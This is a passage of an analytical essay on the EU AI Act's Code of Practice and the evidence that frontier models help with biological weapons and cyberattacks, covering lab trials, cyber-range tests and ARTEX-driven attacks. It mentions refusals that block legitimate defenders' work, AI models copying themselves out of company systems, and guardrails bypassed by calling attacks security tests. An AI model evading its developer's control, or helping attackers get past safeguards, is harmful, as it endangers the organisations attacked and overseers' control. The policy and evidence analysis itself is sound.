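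One exemption from outside evaluation is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must have no reason to expect it to cause harm in a materially different way. If the company later releases a smaller and cheaper version of Heron that scores lower on every relevant test, it can skip the outside evaluation for that version. Heron itself cannot qualify if it is clearly more capable than any model the company knows well enough to compare it with.

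A reference model will normally have gone through the whole procedure, but Samwald and colleagues also accept one that was on the market before they published the chapter in July 2025. The company must know such a model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model could still serve as the standard for a new one even if no outsider had examined it under the Code.

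The other exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people can competently test a model for its ability to help with a nuclear weapon, so some exception like this is hard to avoid. But the company that wants to release the model also judges how much the missing evaluation should count.

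After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exception applies. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Safety and security measures

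The company chooses its own safeguards. The Code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering what users type and what the model answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them, given how the company releases the model. The company can filter every request if it runs Heron on its own servers, but if it publishes the parameters, anyone can run Heron without the filter, so the company cannot rely on the filter to make the risk acceptable.

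The Code is more specific about security. The company must name the attackers it intends to stop. At a minimum, these include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and insiders, including disgruntled employees and AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. A foreign intelligence service could have far more money, but the company must plan for one only if it counts as an "expected" attacker, which the company again decides for itself.

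The security measures include encrypting the parameters, keeping a register of every device that stores them, checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them, and isolating the model from other systems. The company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitment also ends once the company publishes the parameters.

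### Reporting to the AI Office and assigning responsibility

Before releasing Heron, the company must write a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that officials can see how the model behaved. The company must also explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. If outsiders tested the model, the company must attach any available reports from them. If nobody did, it must show which exception applied.

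The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the day of the release. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval, whereas a medicine's manufacturer may not sell it until a regulator agrees. If the AI Office disagrees with the company's decision to release the model, it has to step in afterwards.

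For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months. It must also update the report when something seriously undermines the original reasoning, such as new tools that let Heron act on a computer by itself. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

The public sees much less. The company has to publish a summary of the framework and the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive information.

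The Code also requires the company to assign responsibility for managing the risk and for monitoring how it is managed. A board or similar body must oversee both and receive independent assurance that the process works. The company can satisfy the Code by making the head of research responsible for managing the risk and having a chief risk officer with no role in research or products monitor it. The separation matters because the head of research may want Heron released on time. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and it should not punish employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

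### Reporting serious incidents

The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code replaces this with a deadline for each kind of harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
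| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. If a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital's network on 1 June and the police tell the company about it on 20 June, the company must report by 25 June. It cannot wait for proof that Heron contributed to the break-in if it suspects that this is reasonably likely. According to Samwald and colleagues, the company may report later only in exceptional circumstances.

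The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the company is doing in response. An analysis of the causes can follow later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of fault, which gives companies less reason to conceal one.

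To help a company learn of incidents, the Code requires it to look beyond its own records, for example at police and media reports, and to tell users and downstream providers how to report an incident. A failed attempt does not trigger a reporting deadline. If Heron's filters stop the criminal at the first request, the company need not file a report, but it may have to revisit its risk assessment if the attempt revealed a weakness.

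### What signing the Code does in law

The obligations in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a company signs the Code, which only helps companies meet them. The European Commission stresses that the Code "does not impose obligations".

Sources disagree about what a company gains by signing the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in another way. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a law firm's briefing, says the Code "does not provide legal certainty". Part of the confusion is over whether a company that follows the Code has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must treat it as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary.

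Articles 53 and 55 presume compliance only for companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. The presumption extends only to the duties that the standard covers, according to the text of Article 55 on activeMind.legal. Following a code of practice does not create this presumption, but providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Under the Code's safety chapter, adherence is likewise not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

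Article 56 does not add a presumption either. Under the 2024 text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the AI Office and the AI Board assess whether a code is adequate. The Commission may separately approve the code through an implementing act, which gives it "general validity" across the EU. The Code's adequacy assessment took place on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The Commission's page on the Code mentions that assessment but no implementing act.

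The distinction makes the drafting ambiguous. Articles 53 and 55 require providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to show compliance by "alternative adequate means". Read strictly, "approved" could refer to the implementing act, in which case even signatories would have to show compliance another way. The Commission instead accepts adherence to a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. Its reading fits the purpose of the provision better, because a code that nobody could rely on would be pointless.

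Signing the Code still has practical advantages. The Commission checks mainly whether a signatory follows the Code, and under the Guidelines it may take this into account when it sets a fine. In the first year it also treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, but this ended on 2 August 2026.

A company that does not sign the Code must tell the AI Office how it complies. The Guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. They also warn that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A non-signatory that ignored the chapter would therefore struggle to show that its own methods were adequate.

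### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include six large American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM), Mistral AI from France and Aleph Alpha from Germany. The other 13 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. The safety chapter matters only to signatories with a model in the upper tier, so the length of the list is a poor measure of how many companies that chapter affects.

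xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. It must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. When it announced its decision in July 2025, the company said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all, as PPC Land reported when the Commission released the Guidelines. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not listed as signatories either.

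Kaplan's second complaint is partly right. The Code contains provisions on outside evaluators, risk committees and a five-day deadline, none of which Article 55 mentions. These provisions are not legally binding, because a company can decline to sign the Code and propose another way to comply. But it must then persuade the AI Office that its approach is adequate, and the Office will probably compare that approach with the Code. By refusing to sign, Meta gains more freedom in how it meets its duties, but it must still meet all of them.

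## Misuse to make biological weapons

Biological attacks are rare, partly because the few people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains. A model that supplied the expertise would weaken that protection. The Code of Practice lists this danger among those that developers of models with systemic risk must assess, but its inclusion does not show that models materially help attackers.

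The claim that a model "helps with bioweapons" can mean that it can state dangerous facts, that it helps a novice do laboratory work, or that it helps an expert design something new. Any of these can be true without the others. A model that can describe every published method may still be useless to someone who cannot keep cells alive in a dish, and advice that saves a virologist months of work may only confuse a beginner. Help for novices would mainly increase the number of possible attackers, while help for experts could make an attack worse.

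### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Of the participants, 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

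Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with a model completed it (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The models looked more useful on single tasks. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

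Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than twice as likely. Active Site, which ran the trial, interprets the result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as "some confidence there was not a large effect", along with signs of modest help.

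The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

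### Why the models helped so little

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. Another possible explanation is that written advice cannot teach a person to handle a pipette. This fits with participants in both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

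Rodriguez and colleagues' main example is a task in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before starting the bench work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues count only 29 people who began the bench work with a plan that could have succeeded, which makes the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41%. The lower rate had made it look as if most of the 56 failed for lack of manual skill.

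The higher figure may slightly overstate novices' ability, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. The finding still affects how to interpret the trial today, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Bad advice becomes less of a barrier as models improve, but it is an inference that better advice would make novices more successful. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, although the developer Reflection says it has begun some.

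### What models know

Models overtook most specialists on written questions some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. The scores below come from *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

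| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, within their own fields | 22% |
| Novices with help from models | 28% |
| The leading model in early 2025, alone | 44% |
| The latest models in the 2026 article, alone | 55–61% |

The novices using a model did much worse than a model working alone. They did not know what to ask or did not recognise a good answer, so a model's score on this test is a poor measure of how much it helps the person using it.

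Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much AI models help novices with biology, using only tasks done on a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of problems, one group with access to several models and the other with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

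Both results are weaker than they sound. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the underlying accuracy as about 5% without models and 17% with them, so even the novices who had help got most answers wrong. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues wanted the novices to have ample time. Ten people with no scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice work, which is a small group to support a claim about novices in general.

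Test questions are also better defined than research problems. *LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology tasks that replaces an easier one, requires open-ended answers and makes models find the papers and files they need. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the older set, depending on the model.

This casts little doubt on the claim that models can provide dangerous information. *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (SFist, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts who test chatbots for the companies got detailed answers from several chatbots, including points the experts had not thought to ask about. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90% of participants said that safeguards gave them little trouble. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reply that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. They have a point, because uplift is measured against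 what a person could find anyway. But public information may be scattered over hundreds of papers, and most people lack the skill to assemble it.

### Help for people with training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the trial with novices tested the group for whom the models were least useful. But among the trial's 153 participants, prior experience in biology made no detectable difference to how much a model helped with growing cells. All of them were near-beginners, so this result is weak evidence about graduate students and no evidence about professionals.

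Design differs from following a known method, and biologists increasingly do it with specialised software that usually takes expertise to run. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could run such software for somebody else. They used seven models as agents that could browse the web, write code and carry out a series of steps. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool suited a given function, but all seven did worse when the same sort of question came inside a realistic design problem.

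Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools, one of which was ESM3, the protein model that falls outside the Commission's definition of a general-purpose model. The agents could operate them, but most did not succeed every time, and they often failed because of ordinary data-handling errors. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably improve the results. Models available only through their developers' services often refused, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may let non-experts use these tools, and they call for more direct tests of the agents' design abilities. They did not make anything in a laboratory, and there seems to be no public laboratory trial that measures how much models help experts.

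In September 2026 Anthropic said it had banned working scientists in five cases where their use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying it cannot "assert that they intended harm". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, one of the scientists was preparing a grant application for research that can serve vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic found signs of a link to a military institute. The cases show that trained people want AI help with research that could support weapons, but not that anyone has built a weapon with it.

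### How developers rate their own models

Developers have more data about their models than anyone else, and some now publish ratings of their models' capabilities. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help novices create known threats. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

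Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5, it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion in June 2026 about Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, but found that judgement much less clear than earlier ones. It thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons "limited", but says it is uncertain.

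The Indian Express reports that, according to Anthropic, models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but its newer models can. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial with novices.

All of these are self-assessments, and the company also sets the threshold it assesses against. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The old threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. The new threshold seems harder to meet, so a finding that a model falls below it is less reassuring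 than it would have been before.

Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. In a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive evaluations, which others cannot easily repeat. The company's controls can also fail without anyone outside noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse that became public because Anthropic disclosed it. The company also downgraded its own verdict from February.

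Self-assessments can also be weak evidence that a model poses little risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection concludes that neither its own model, Beam, nor a competitor, Kimi K3, gives novices material help. Because each participant relied on one of the two models alone, the trial can show whether Beam gives more help than a model already in circulation, but not whether either model is more useful than a search engine. Reflection also says that the result is not statistically significant.

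A developer may have reasons to understate a danger before a release, and perhaps also to overstate how powerful its model is. I would not assume that these incentives cancel out.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

Sceptics accept that models know a lot of biology but deny that this matters much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies and found that, in those with a proper comparison, using a model gave no statistically significant advantage over using the internet. In one, RAND had 45 people plan an attack, and in another OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. An attacker must also obtain materials, make the agent in a laboratory and release it. Those steps need equipment and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly write down. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000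 people worldwide have the skills and access. They call biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and would give more attention to specialised biological models. Several of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, though their argument doesn't depend on that.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of an attack that takes seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack as a whole then has a 0.5^7 chance of success, or about 0.8%. Help with planning improves the odds at one or two steps, and the overall chance stays very low.

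The reply to Olvera uses the same multiplication. Qureshi and colleagues cite a model by Sandberg and Nelson in which making several steps easier raises the chance of an attack succeeding, even if no single step becomes easy. If an AI model raises four of Olvera's seven steps from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all seven rises from 0.8% to 0.7^4 × 0.5^3, or 3%. That is still low for one attacker, as Olvera says, but the almost fourfold increase would matter to a government worried about many possible attackers.

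Neither calculation proves much, because the inputs are invented. If an attacker has no way to get the materials, better advice on the other six steps makes no difference, and this is the strongest point in favour of Peppin and colleagues' view. But simply multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt at each step, when a patient attacker can try again.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. It argues that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic techniques. The trial with novices partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from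 a mentor. Yet after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, about 94% of all participants had not completed the core sequence, even though they did not have to obtain materials or set up. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, which exists to reduce this risk, and they seem to me too quick to call the barrier a myth.

The age of the evidence is a better reason for doubt. Peppin and colleagues reviewed models of the GPT-4 generation, and the trial ended in August 2025. Both findings may be true of those models but not of the ones the duties now cover. However, the age of the findings is not evidence that newer models make biological weapons easier to build.

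### How far the premise holds

The most capable models could plausibly give people material help in causing large-scale harm with biological weapons, but this is unproven. The case is weakest for complete novices, who got little or no benefit from the models in the only large laboratory trial. It is stronger for people with some training, who can use the information the models provide, but the evidence for this group comes mostly from computer tasks and the companies' own judgements.

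I think that is enough to justify requiring developers to test for the danger, since the possible harm is very large and they can run the tests before release. It is weaker grounds for requiring a developer to withhold a particular model. Repeating the trial with current models and more experienced participants would help decide the matter, though perhaps less than hoped. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

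## Misuse for cyberattacks

The novices in the laboratory trial had to carry out a model's advice themselves. A cyberattack happens on computers, so a model that can run commands can do much of the work itself, and testers can measure its ability without recruiting people to use it. Attackers have also begun to use models this way, so there are real cases to study as well as tests.

### What a simulated attack measures

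The simplest cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A real intruder has to combine many such steps across a whole network, often while defenders are monitoring it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the puzzles' lack of realism and of defensive monitoring among the reasons for building these harder tests.

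One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

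This network has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real company, an alarm might lead staff to stop the attack, so a model that sets off alarms while completing the range could still fail against a competent security team. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access.

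A range is also supposed to have no consequences outside the simulation, so a successful run does not show how much an attack would cost its victim or how quickly the victim would recover. However, AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The score may understate what a model can do. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

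### How fast the results changed

By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

AISI's larger collection of shorter tasks is better evidence of progress. AISI timed human experts on each task or asked them how long it would take, then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this length was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised this to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially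 better than either trend predicted.

The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a length. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

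Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks. Results on AISI's expert-level puzzles support that comparison. According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. This is a fair criticism of the claim that Mythos was unique, but it doesn't weaken the case for regulating such models, since it means that two developers reached the same level in the same spring.

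### A better-protected network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to take administrative control of the company's research network. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

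AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the cybersecurity simulation in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

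Few attackers would have the conditions of these runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the machines ran automated protection but no security team responded to it, and that one of the protections built into Windows was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. This mistake seems to me the most important limitation, because it meant the models did not have to break in from outside. AISI plans to test models both with and without this access in the next version.

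Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Both statements can be true because many companies have no capable security team.

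AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This omission matters less for cyberattacks than for biology, where it would be serious because novices with a model's help scored far below the model working alone. If a model can finish a cyberattack unaided, a person only has to choose the target and start the attack, so even a beginner would get most of the benefit. But the beginner would need a version without safeguards, or a way around them.

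### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities on its own scale, where "Critical" comes above "High". A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.

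OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged its own model against it, as Anthropic did with biological weapons. Unlike in Anthropic's case, outsiders have published results that support the company's conclusion. They are AISI and Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model therefore failed more than 60% of these challenges, despite its perfect record on Zero Energy.

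OpenAI released the model anyway, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors them across a wider span of activity.

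A 91.5% refusal rate would not by itself stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who keeps trying gives OpenAI more chances to notice, which is why much of the protection comes from the monitoring.

### Attacks on real organisations

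In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it described as the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, treats the disclosure as the moment when AI went from assisting hackers to doing the hacking itself, but adds no evidence of its own. The claim about how much the model did depends on Anthropic's records of how its customers used Claude, and there seems to be no public outside check of those records.

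Outsiders have confirmed much more about attacks that use ARTEX, a free tool for authorised security testing that a developer known only as Autumn-27 published in July 2026. The user names a target and a goal, and AI agents divide up the work. ARTEX contains no model of its own but connects to other companies' models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI said in a notice of 13 November that attackers had used the tool against organisations around the world since at least August, and that some had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

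Other investigators reached similar conclusions from their own evidence. Microsoft saw Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that the security company Check Point found more than 1,600 installations open to the internet and got into the databases of ten. The developer withdrew the original in October, but copies still circulate.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several of the known cases. An attacker who combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at South Korean banks. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them using ARTEX, in which the thieves took about 8.2 million records. A Chinese espionage group tried more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. In another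 campaign, attackers who had compromised a backup service tried to reach more than 2,250 of its customers, and the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 victims. Most of these attempts apparently failed, but an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply doesn't need a high success rate.

The European Commission was also attacked. It detected the attack on 22 October 2026 and took several applications offline. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" and said that the attackers had misused a publicly available tool, which he would not name. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as ARTEX. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the attack reportedly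 disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. The Commission had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole, but its investigation was still open.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called a later attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still down a week afterwards, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of that rise could be because victims have learned to look for signs of AI.

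Nobody knows how many of these attacks would have happened without a model, because there is no control group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports Microsoft's finding that ARTEX relies on existing tools and adds no new methods of attack. The weaknesses are mostly old as well. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. This suggests that AI did not create the problem. But the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, which is material help even if an expert could have done the same by hand.

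A bigger problem for the first premise is that it concerns the most capable models, while ARTEX's users mostly choose others. On the installations the FBI examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and showed no visible guardrails when the user described the work as a security test. These attacks are therefore weak evidence of how much the strongest models add to attackers' abilities. The test results are a better guide to that and to what attackers will have later. AISI finds that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber ability, and Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra during 2027.

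### Do defenders gain as much?

A company can use the same abilities to search its own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. A legal duty that pushes developers to restrict those abilities might therefore leave everyone less secure. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictions on the best models delay the response to live attacks, while attackers have no such limits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) confirms that many defenders have met high refusal rates. The ARTEX cases support Bianco's complaint, since the attackers mostly chose models that did not refuse.

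The usual proposal is for developers to give defenders access first. The Decoder reports that AISI sees the lag between closed and downloadable models as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview, and in August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Code of Practice allows such early access for defenders, so a developer can follow it without denying them access.

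But a head start of a few months only helps those who can use it. A large software company may find and repair a flaw within days. A hospital with old equipment may wait months for a repair that its supplier never makes, and it probably has no one on staff who could use a vetted model. Haigh advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours and taking systems offline if nobody can maintain them, which is sound but expensive. Defenders may well have the advantage in the long run, since one repair can protect every user who installs it, but until then attackers can exploit any system that has not been repaired.

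I think this is a strong argument against making models refuse all cyber work, but it doesn't refute the first premise, which doesn't depend on what else the models are good for.

### A stronger case than for pathogens

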